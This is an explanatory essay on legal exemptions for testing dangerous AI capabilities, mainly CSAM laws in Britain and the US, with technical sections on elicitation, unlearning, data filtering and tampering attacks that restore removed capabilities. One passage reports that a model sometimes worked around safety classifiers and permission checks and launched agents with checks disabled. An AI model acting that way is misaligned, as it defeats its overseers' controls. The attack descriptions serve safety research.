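# Testing exemptions in bans on dangerous AI capabilities

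## What is a testing exemption, and which prohibitions on AI need one?

A testing exemption, or carve-out, is a legal rule that permits otherwise forbidden acts when people do them to find, measure or remove a dangerous capability in an AI system. Exemptions are needed because a law against a dangerous capability can apply to people who want to remove it as well as those who want to exploit it. The most developed legal example concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or other content that sexually abuses or exploits children, including AI-generated images where the law covers them.

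Suppose a company has trained a model to generate images from text. Nobody wanted it to produce CSAM, but the engineers suspect that it can. The obvious way to check is to ask it to. If it does, the engineers have made an illegal image and the company possesses it. If it doesn't, they may still have attempted a crime, depending on the country, and they have learned only that one request failed.

British ministers described this position in November 2025, when they proposed a change to the law. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), developers could not safety-test their models because creating and possessing the material was a crime. A Home Office paper of the same day, the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), made the slightly weaker claim that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". A company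 that faces only a legal risk can sometimes take advice and go ahead, which it could not do under a plain prohibition.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, found that developers report either testing lawful stand-ins for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or avoiding CSAM tests entirely. The evidence for avoidance comes from earlier research by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which drew on 52 interviews. These covered educators, police, legislators and victims as well as platform staff, so the number of companies behind that finding is probably small. An industry guide, the Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, likewise steers red teams (testers who act as attackers) towards scenarios they can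 test lawfully.

A team might test whether a model can generate adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children, and use these stand-ins to infer whether it can generate child sexual abuse material. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, warn that the model may represent the real target differently from the stand-ins, in which case the team overstates its results or misses a failure.

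### Five things a law can forbid

Legislators can ban making a system, possessing it, supplying it to others, using it, or producing a particular output with it. A ban on one of these does not necessarily cover the others. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government telling the House of Lords that AI-generated abuse images were already illegal in Britain, but the specially adapted models that produced them were not. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) fills that gap for England and Wales by making it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The section is not yet in force and has no start date.

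A ban on output affects testers most directly, because they are trying to measure that output. A ban on possession affects an outside laboratory or charity that obtains a suspect model to study it, which breaks the law before it has generated anything. A ban on making applies to the original developer, and can also apply to a tester who trains a model further to find out the most it can do. Deliberately drawing out a model's full ability, by prompts, tools or training, is called elicitation. As worded, the British offence of "adapting" might cover a researcher who trained a model on forbidden material only to see how fast it learned.

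Bans on sale or public use mostly don't affect testers, because a company that runs its own model in-house supplies it to nobody. Minnesota's law on "nudification", the use of AI to strip clothing from pictures of real people, applies to anyone who controls a website or software and lets users do this, does it on their behalf, or advertises the service. An in-house test has no users in that sense. Outside testing is the exception, since a developer who sends a copy of its model to an independent evaluator has arguably supplied it. Open publication is a harder case still, and *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) treats the question of whether police could arrest someone merely for publishing a generative model as legally complex.

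Permission for one of the five acts does not extend to the others. Kale and colleagues describe who may do what, mainly from an American perspective. Reporting hotlines, which receive reports of CSAM from the public and platforms, may hold the material and train detection software on it. They may not generate it, so they cannot test whether an image model can produce it. Police may do all of these things but often lack the money or technical skill. The organisations with the legal power to run the test are mostly different from those able to run it well.

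A ban on possessing images would also ban possessing certain models if a court decided that their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, counted as images. US Justice Department guidance counts data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image, and Mai and colleagues ask whether weights could be such data. The evidence suggests that the weights of large general models are not, since one study they cite recovered only 109 near copies from 350,000 of the most-duplicated training images. Researchers have done much less work on the small add-on files that adapt a model to one subject, which abusers use for much of their customising.

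### Capability, purpose and behaviour

Drafters also have to decide whether a system's capability, purpose or behaviour triggers the ban. Its capability is what it can do if someone tries hard enough, its purpose is what the maker built it for, and its behaviour is what it tends to do in ordinary use. Mai and colleagues call this behaviour propensity, meaning how readily the system produces the forbidden material compared with everything else.

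A system's purpose, capability and behaviour can easily differ. Mai and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers asked 155 face-swapping services to put faces onto nude images. Seventy per cent complied, and the rest had some guardrail that led to a refusal. Those refusals are evidence of behaviour, but they don't show whether the underlying model could have made the images with the guardrail switched off, which is the first thing an attacker with a copy of the model would try. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of purpose and capability differing. It is a general-purpose product, but it undressed people in pictures on a large scale. An apology quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* attributed the episode to "a failure in safeguards".

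Legislatures differ on whether a ban should depend on a tool's intended purpose or its function. The British offence covers things "made or adapted for use" in creating abuse images, which is a test of purpose. Texas forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and Tennessee's law depends on what the tool's designer meant it for. Minnesota's law depends on what the service does, regardless of anyone's intent.

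The choice of test determines whether the company with the suspect image model breaks the law by owning it. Under a purpose test it does not, because it built a general image generator, but the separate ban on output still makes it illegal to examine the model. Under a pure capability test, the company would be in breach from the day the model gained the ability, whether or not anybody knew.

Models can develop abilities that nobody planned. Kale and colleagues trained image models on photographs of blonde people and photographs of people wearing glasses, but none of blonde people wearing glasses. Once the training data passed a certain threshold, the models could draw that combination anyway. Kale and colleagues call this concept fusion, and the worry is that a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children will combine those too. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught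 of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) includes a related experiment, described by Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University. About 94 per cent of the pictures of children were removed from the training data, but the model could still draw a child wearing glasses.

Glasses stand in for nudity in that experiment, and nobody can say with confidence how far the result carries over, because the direct experiment is a crime. Still, the result suggests that a developer may not be able to establish what its model can do by reading through the training data. Combination can also happen after training. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general picture-editing model used with an add-on file that has learned one person's likeness. Neither is an abuse generator alone, but the two together may be.

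Rules that excuse ignorance work badly when AI models can have capabilities nobody planned. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person who possesses or supplies an abuse-image generator has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A website that hosts other people's models is therefore in a weaker position if it suspects one of them than if it had never looked. Without a lawful way to follow up a suspicion, the website's safest course is to avoid learning anything that might raise one.

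### The legal forms an exemption can take

The forms below differ in who has to prove what, and in how sure a tester can be before starting work.

A scope exclusion places an activity outside the law altogether. European Union law on AI uses this form often. The British Act has a small example, under which an internet provider "does not commit an offence" merely by carrying a user's data across its network. In principle the prosecutor must show that the conduct falls inside the offence, although some legal systems make the accused prove that an exception applies. A tester who clearly fits the description can start work with confidence and without asking anyone, but this also means that nobody has checked the tester.

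Under a defence, the act still falls within the offence, but the accused is acquitted if certain facts are shown at trial. The same Act provides a defence for people who possess or make a generator for the purposes of preventing, detecting or investigating crime. The accused has to "prove" that purpose, normally on the balance of probabilities. A company testing its own safeguards could argue that it was preventing crime, and it might well be right, but it would know for certain only after an investigation in which the police might seize its computers. Few company lawyers would approve a testing programme on those terms.

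With a licence, an official approves a named person or body before the work begins, usually with conditions. A holder who can produce the licence has little left to prove except that the work stayed within its terms. This gives holders about as much certainty as the law can offer, though the official can usually suspend or withdraw the licence. The act remains a crime for everyone else. A licence can also be combined with a defence, as in Britain's planned technology testing defence, which only testers authorised by a minister could use.

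A safe harbour is a promise, made in law or sometimes by a company, to protect anyone who meets published conditions from prosecution or lawsuits, without requiring individual approval. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines it as legal protection for hackers engaged in "good faith" research. The person claiming protection must usually show that they met the conditions, so how sure they can be of protection depends on how clearly the conditions are written. People can disagree about what counts as "good faith", but they would have less room to disagree about a rule that testers must use a disconnected machine and delete the results within a fixed number of days.

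A testing exemption also binds only the party that grants it. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, people who test ordinary software for security flaws can rely on company safe harbours and Justice Department safeguards, while AI safety researchers have no comparable protection. A company can agree not to sue a researcher or close an account, but it cannot waive criminal law, and one legislature cannot waive another's laws. Arkansas's CSAM law has an exception for adversarial testing, but Mithani points out that it gives no protection against the stricter federal statutes. The good-faith safe harbour proposed for American states in OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* would have the same limit.

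The weakest form is a prosecutor's promise not to charge. The standard example is the US Justice Department's revision, on 19 May 2022, of its charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) reports that federal prosecutors "should decline prosecution" of good-faith security research that would otherwise violate the Act. The conduct stays illegal. *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases* (Marañon, 2022) describes the policy as advice to prosecutors, and a researcher whom they charged anyway could not rely on it for an acquittal. A later administration can also withdraw the policy. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Mithani interviewed, would accept a similar letter or an executive order for CSAM testing but prefers legislation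 for this reason.

### Finding, removing and checking

An exemption may cover up to three activities. Detection means finding out whether a model has the prohibited capability. Removal, or remediation, means eliminating the capability or blocking its use, for instance by filtering the training data, retraining the model or adding safeguards. Checking means confirming that the removal worked and, in a careful programme, that it still holds after a little more training.

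Permission for one of these activities does not imply permission for the others. The American hacking policy covers all three fairly well, since the Department of Justice defines good-faith research as the "testing, investigation, and/or correction" of a flaw. The British definition of technology testing is narrower. It covers investigating whether someone made a technology to create prohibited material, testing whether it can do so, and activities connected to that testing. A second test after a repair probably qualifies, but the definition does not mention the repair itself. That omission is a problem only if engineers cannot make the repair with lawful data. Kale and colleagues note that methods for making a model resist harmful retraining often require training on the task that the developer wants to obstruct.

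It would be worse if a law let a company delete a capability but never test for it again, because the company would have to assume the deletion had worked. The Home Office complained in its memorandum that developers could neither identify failed safeguards nor verify that an intervention had worked.

Testers who are allowed to do any of this work are usually expected to do it in an isolated environment, a computing setting with no connection to outside networks and no access for outside people. This limits the effect of the model's output on the world. The British government said in 2025 that it would gather experts to design safeguards to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal content, and support researchers' wellbeing. Isolation helps with data and leaks but does little for the researchers who have to look at the images.

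The legal effect of isolation depends on the ban. Keeping a model on a disconnected machine comes close to complying with a ban on supply. Isolation has no effect by itself under a ban on making, possession or output, because an engineer who generates an image in a sealed room has still made it. Under those bans, isolation can only be a condition that a legislature attaches to an exemption.

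## Why does finding and removing a capability involve exercising it?

Engineers have few ways to find out whether a model can do something without getting it to do it. A model's abilities lie in billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand, so there is no code to read, and the training data is an unreliable guide. Developers instead run the model and examine its output, and they run it again after trying to remove a capability.

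*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, divides this work into two stages. Developers first assess whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, they add safeguards and assess those. An engineer doing both stages has four jobs: getting the model to show the capability, finding its source, removing or blocking it, and checking that it is gone. A strict ban can forbid a necessary part of each job.

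### Drawing the capability out

A test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because someone else may write a better prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that the worst behaviour testers find by trying prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. Testers can't try every prompt, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) than particles in the known universe.

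Testers therefore push the model harder than an ordinary user would. They show it worked examples of the task, run software that searches for prompts likely to succeed, or fine-tune it (train it further on a small amount of chosen material). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation group METR, found commitments to elicit full capabilities in seven of the twelve safety policies that AI companies had published.

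Safeguards interfere with elicitation, so developers test without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a "helpful-only" version of the model that has no safeguards. In one test, that version ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Outside evaluators also tested versions with and without harmlessness training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports tests on the model without the additional protections applied in public use.

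A low score can also mean that the model refused or held back. Anthropic checked an earlier model for this, according to the company's account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. It drew 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only version, and had another model look for refusals and deliberate inaccuracy.

Testers who succeed in eliciting a dangerous capability breach a ban on output, and if they fine-tune the model to elicit it, they may also breach a ban on making a model with that capability. A ban on possessing such a model would cover the helpful-only version, which is probably the most dangerous copy the company has.

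### Tracing it to a source

Engineers who hope to remove a capability usually start with the training data, and they need examples to find the documents responsible for it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop language models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They began with 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications, and had a language model list the key terms. They flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. They also trained a second program to sort documents more finely, using 198,184 documents that included examples of dual-use biology labelled by experts.

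In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) searched for individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, because a harmless article may contain one harmful paragraph. They also needed examples to train their classifier, and took them from a set of 128,000 documents.

The act that a ban might prohibit here is holding harmful data. In biology this is a small obstacle, since the documents O'Brien and colleagues started from are available to researchers who register for them. For child sexual abuse material, a reporting hotline could in principle build the filter from the material it already holds and give the filter to the developer.

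That arrangement works only if the capability comes from particular documents. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model might combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis. The engineer would then have to go back to testing the model itself.

### Removing or blocking it

With data filtering, developers delete the documents that would teach the capability, then train the model on the rest. If the filter is good enough, they don't need to remove the capability afterwards, but applying a new filter to an existing model means retraining it from the beginning.

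In unlearning, engineers train a finished model a little further so that it gets worse on a "forget set" of unwanted material while staying good at everything else. The baseline for most later work is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a 2024 method that pushes the model's internal activity on forget-set text towards a random pattern. Li and colleagues published it together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge closely related to weapons-making.

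Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, but the ability to fulfil them remains in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes this training as a behavioural "wrapper" over existing capabilities. Unlearning may also leave much of the ability in place. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports Łucki and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly obscures knowledge.

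The evidence for filtering is better. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data. For another, a strict filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in the final phase. The filtered models scored at about chance on WMDP biology questions when they rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not measurably fall. Filtering took less than one per cent of the computation used for training.

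Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the medical text that their filter had removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their models took one step in the opposite direction on this text, which made them worse at predicting it. A model of about one billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for one trained with filtering alone.

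Another approach is to let the model learn the capability in a part that engineers can detach. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and steered the training on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language into separate modules. Switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) suggests using a similar method to get two models from one training run, a safe one for the public and a fully capable one for vetted users.

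Developers could violate a strict ban in different ways depending on which of these methods they use. Detachable modules require the developer to build the prohibited capability before removing it. Unlearning requires having both the capable model and the harmful data, and some forms deliberately provoke the unwanted behaviour. In latent adversarial training, for example, engineers disturb the model's internal activity until it produces the behaviour, then train the model not to produce it. Refusal training can often use harmless text, but a ban on capability would still prohibit the resulting model.

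Filtering comes closest to avoiding the forbidden act, because a filtered model may never gain the capability. But building the filter requires examples, and *DETER* involves training on the documents that a filter is meant to keep out. Researchers also need a comparison, and every filtering experiment in this section measured success against a matching unfiltered model. Making that model would be an offence if the capability were prohibited.

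### Checking that it has gone

A relearning test shows whether a repair removed a capability or only hid it. Testers train the repaired model on a limited amount of the removed material and measure how quickly the capability returns. They often split the material in two, training on one part and testing on the other, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes. If the model recovers facts from the part it wasn't retrained on, it must have kept them, or at least enough to work them out.

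Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods in this way. They started with a version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and used each method to suppress its knowledge of dual-use biology. Then they attacked the resulting models with five kinds of prompting and six kinds of tampering, which included fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to WMDP's biology questions for the original model and four of the methods, compared with 25% for guessing.

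| Model | No attack | Best prompting attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Representation Rerouting had the best overall score for removing the knowledge without damaging the rest of the model. A tester who could only send prompts would have concluded that it worked, because the best prompting attack raised the model's knowledge score by only two points, but tampering raised it by 40 points. Tamper Attack Resistance was the only method that withstood tampering, and it left the model struggling to write fluently. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning (small updates to the weights) were enough to undo leading unlearning methods.

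Models trained on filtered data resist relearning a removed capability for longer. Those of O'Brien and colleagues still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of dual-use biology text. They also resisted fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which quickly undid a rival method called circuit breaking even though the articles weren't chosen to restore the capability.

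Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the training data of biological models with up to 3 billion parameters. The largest model got clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance with at most about 80 US dollars of computer time. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars. They assume that the attacker already has suitable data, and that the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues tried would be enough, which the results in *Deep Ignorance* don't show. The true cost may be several times higher, but a hobbyist could still afford it. Filtering has worked better than unlearning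 in most of these comparisons, but it hasn't made capabilities expensive to restore.

Relearning tests are awkward for legislators because they require the material everyone wanted to get rid of. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a test that retrains the model on samples of the original forget data. A company that had deleted its copy couldn't run this test. The paper also includes retraining on different but related data, which might be lawful to hold, but this measures whether the capability comes back indirectly.

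When a model fails a relearning test, the tester has recreated the prohibited capability. A ban on making such a capability covers this step more clearly than any other in the cycle, because the tester trained the model towards the capability knowing that the training might succeed.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a developer has repaired a model and tests it with 3,000 independent prompts representative of what users will ask. None produces the prohibited output. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. The developer can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, since a model with a higher rate would usually have failed at least once.

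If the model goes into wide use, a failure rate at the upper bound of one in a thousand would mean 10,000 failures over 10 million similar requests. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000.

Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks or, very occasionally, started other agents with permission checks disabled. If a model fails on 0.01 per cent of prompts, a test of 3,000 prompts will miss the problem about three times in four. The developer would need about 30,000 clean results to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.01 per cent, and about 30 million to lower it to one in 10 million.

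All of this assumes that users ask representative questions, but attackers don't. They can keep trying and learn from each refusal. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, someone who made a thousand attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, OpenAI counts the model as successful on some tests only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. A few days after publishing its report, the company added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

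A law that permitted only one or two tests would be of little use. After one clean result, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 95 per cent, and after two it is still 78 per cent. The developer would also need to start again after each repair, because the earlier results apply to the unrepaired model. An exemption therefore has to cover repeated tests on successive versions.

Finding and removing a capability doesn't necessarily require testers to produce thousands of banned outputs. One is enough to show that a model has the capability, and the tester can then return to removing it. Testers need thousands of attempts mainly to support the claim that the capability is gone, and if that claim is true, the attempts will produce no banned outputs. A legislator could reasonably allow many attempts but require testers to stop at the first success, except where they need to measure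 how often the model still produces banned outputs.

### Can testers avoid the forbidden act?

Opponents of an exemption can point out that most of the experiments above didn't need one. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, as did Glarou and Jaggi. Roland and colleagues first tried their modules on children's stories, removing topics such as "Alien Encounters". The WMDP questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Using these substitutes, researchers have found that filtering usually outlasts unlearning and that unlearning often comes undone in a few steps, and they have published all of this work openly. A legislator may well ask why anyone needs permission to use harmful tasks when research has progressed this far without them.

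This argument is largely right for developing methods. Whether a method deletes knowledge or hides it depends on how it changes the weights, and there is no obvious reason why that should differ between cardiology and anthrax. But when a developer wants to confirm that a particular model lacks a particular capability, a proxy test shows only that the model is bad at the proxy.

The proxies also have faults. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. Even this filtered version measures factual knowledge, and someone trying to make a weapon would need much more than facts.

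Testers can also examine harmless components separately, as image companies do when they test for adult nudity and for ordinary pictures of children. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards one at a time because it helps engineers find the weak one, but adds that testing them together can reveal problems that separate tests miss. *Deep Ignorance* gives an example. Filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, but could use it if a document containing it appeared in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented that, but a model with both defences still failed against an attack that combined fine-tuning with a document in the prompt, as did every other defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried. Testing the two attacks only separately would have made the model look safer than it was.

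Suppressing the output is a more promising substitute. A tester doesn't always need the model to write anything, because software can measure the probability the model assigns to a given text. The experiments with medical papers worked this way, and so did the version of WMDP in which models rated each answer separately. This method avoids breaking a ban on output, but the tester must already have the text, which may break a ban on possession.

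Some developers count refusals as successes when they test for dangerous capabilities. *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI's report as saying that the company does this in certain biology tests to get a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. This is a sensible way to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and it spares the tester from producing dangerous material. But it can't show that a repair worked, because a model that refused everything would get the highest possible score for dangerous ability.

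Looking inside a model without running the task can be misleading about what the model can do. Rathi and Radford trained simple detectors on the internal activity of their filtered models and found that the models could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, even though they gave very poor medical advice. Such a detector can confirm that a model recognises a subject, but this is not evidence that the model is skilled in it.

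Smaller models may be too weak to have the prohibited capability, so a developer could test a repair on several of them and project the trend to the large model. These trends are sometimes smooth, but an effect can be much larger or smaller in a small model than in a large one. In *DETER*, suppression tripled the fine-tuning needed to restore medical knowledge in a model with 113 million parameters, but multiplied it by 20 in one with about a billion. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering significantly harmed predictions about viral mutations only in their two largest models.

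The effect of model size can even reverse from one field to another. As Rathi and Radford's language models grew, attackers needed a smaller share of the original training data to restore medical knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models on their main test. Small models are useful for choosing between repairs, but somebody still has to test the full-size model before release.

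The substitutes work best where the surrounding knowledge is lawful and the dangerous part is only a small step beyond it, as in much of biology. They work worst where the output itself is the harm and the law forbids even the reference material. An exemption could therefore require testers to use a substitute where one exists and, before going beyond it, to explain what they can't learn from it.

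### Models with deliberate flaws

Researchers sometimes give a model a bad trait on purpose so that they can practise finding and removing it. They often call such models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice. Because the researchers know the trait is there, they can tell that an inspection method is poor if it finds nothing. In an ordinary model, the same result could mean either that the method is poor or that the model has no bad trait to find.

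Che and colleagues mention work on "password-locked" models, which display an ability only when the prompt contains a secret password. Researchers can use these models to check whether elicitation recovers an ability they know is present. Their own experiments included a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and eight that other developers had trained to refuse them.

A broad ban would apply to these models more clearly than to almost anything else in a laboratory. The researcher creates the flaw on purpose, whereas a company that discovers an unwanted ability in its product can say that it never intended one. The research plan would be strong evidence of the researcher's intent. A ban that depends on purpose might not protect the researcher either, because the project's purpose is safety but the immediate purpose of the training is to create the prohibited capability.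 The British offence of adapting could raise this problem, while the sole-intent test in Texas leaves the researcher more room to argue.

Most of this research can use harmless flaws. A password can hide a model's ability to do arithmetic as easily as its ability to design a pathogen, and arithmetic is probably good enough for testing whether elicitation works in general. The case for building the prohibited version is strongest when a removal method has already worked on harmless flaws and a developer is about to rely on it for a dangerous one. Permission to test existing models would not cover that experiment, because the researcher would first have to create the forbidden capability.

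## How does United States law treat testing for child abuse imagery?

US federal law makes no exception for people who generate CSAM to test a model. The Stanford lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn told Landers, Cuevas and Craig, in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, that there was "no exception or defense in the law for research or testing activities". The statutes contain a few defences, but Congress wrote them for people other than model testers.

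### The offences a tester risks

Most of the relevant offences are in section 2252A of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which still uses the term "child pornography". The same chapter, *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022), defines the term to cover images made with a real child, images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that a viewer couldn't tell from images of a real child. Congress last amended section 2252A in December 2024, changing only a reference to military law. Section 1466A, which deals with obscene images, is covered in the last row of the table.

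| Offence | How a tester might commit it | Prison term for a first conviction | Defences that might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing an image, or accessing one with intent to view it | Saving or opening the model's output | Up to 10 years, or 20 if the child is prepubescent or under 12 | No real child involved; fewer than three images, promptly destroyed or reported |
| Receiving or distributing an image | Downloading output from a remote server, or sending it to a colleague | 5 to 20 years | No real child involved |
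| Producing an altered image of an identifiable child, with intent to distribute it | Testing a photo-editing model and sharing the results | Up to 15 years | None |
| Producing an obscene image of a child, real or imaginary | Running almost any successful test | 5 to 20 years | None |

Under section 2252A, an attempt or a conspiracy carries the same penalty as the completed offence, so a test can be a crime even if the model refuses. A tester who hoped for a refusal could argue that they did not intend to obtain an image. That is harder to argue for someone doing elicitation, who is trying to get the model to produce one.

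The defence for fewer than three images suits people who come across CSAM by accident. To use it, they must act promptly and in good faith, let nobody except law enforcement see the images, and either destroy or report them. A company whose lawful tests unexpectedly produced one illegal image might qualify. A planned testing programme would lose the defence at the third image, and even before that the tester couldn't show an image to the engineer repairing the model. The defence also applies only to possession, so it doesn't help a tester charged with receiving an image from a server.

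Working on a disconnected machine probably doesn't avoid federal law either. The possession offence covers images that have crossed state or national borders and images produced with materials that have crossed them, and most computers contain parts shipped from another state or country.

Testers risk private lawsuits as well as prosecution. Anyone "aggrieved" by a breach of section 2252A can sue for compensation and punitive damages. A child whose face appeared in a test image might well qualify, and a promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute wouldn't stop the claim.

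According to the Tech Coalition, a company that generates an illegal image during testing must report it to the relevant authority, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The coalition has produced a standard template for reporting AI-generated CSAM, which lets a company explain that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. The template helps the police sort their reports, but it gives the company no legal protection, and the report is evidence that the company made the image.

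### Images of children who don't exist

The defence that no real child was involved looks like the most useful one for testers, since image generators make pictures of things that never happened. Congress added it in 2003. Before then, the accused had to show that the people in the images were real adults. The change followed *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects "virtual" child pornography, made without any child, as free speech. The government may ban real CSAM because making it involves abusing a child, and that reason doesn't apply when no child took part. Pfefferkorn notes in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that virtual material is not protected if it is obscene.

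A tester can't use the defence when an image appears to show an identifiable child, and can't know in advance whether a model will reproduce a face from its training data. It is also unclear when a generated image counts as made without "using" a real child. A prosecutor could argue that a model trained on photographs of children uses those children whenever it generates an image of a child, and the argument would be stronger if the training data included real abuse images. The accused normally has to prove the defence, which would be difficult for an outside tester who had never seen the developer's training data.

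Most sexually explicit images of children would also count as obscene, with only narrow exceptions, according to Lawfare. The obscenity offence does not require that the child "actually exist", a rule quoted in AEI's *Generative AI and Child Sexual Abuse Material*, and even a cartoon can qualify. Section 1466A of the U.S. Code (2010) has its own defence for people who possessed fewer than three images, but not for people who produced them.

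In 2024, federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of generating abuse images with a freely available image model, under section 1466A. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. The government appealed. Even if higher courts upheld the dismissal, it would help a company little, because a company's servers aren't a home and the ban on production would still apply.

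Some images a tester generates may therefore be lawful, but the tester can't tell which until the model has produced them, and perhaps not until a court has ruled. Few companies would run a test whose legality depended on the images it produced.

### Arkansas's exemption

State law adds to the legal risk. OpenAI's child protection blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), cites the campaign Enough Abuse, which counted 45 states with laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. More than half of those laws dated from 2024 and 2025.

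The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) extended two existing offences to AI-generated images that an ordinary person would take for a real child. It exempts images generated in good-faith "adversarial testing" that aims to prevent, detect or mitigate the risk that AI systems will produce such material. The governor signed the bill as Act 977 on 22 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences*.

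This is a scope exclusion, and it is hard to tell who qualifies. It protects an "interactive computer service", a term from federal internet law that fits a company running a public chatbot better than a university laboratory. Testing must take place in a controlled environment and "in collaboration with" an AI developer, which rules out researchers who want to examine a model without its maker's cooperation.

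The definition of adversarial testing could also be read too strictly. It lists several aims, including finding bad behaviour, working out how it arises and stress-testing safeguards, and joins them with "and" to other evaluation methods set out by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. A strict judge could require a test to have all of these aims. Courts would probably read the definition more sensibly, but testers would be relying on them to do so.

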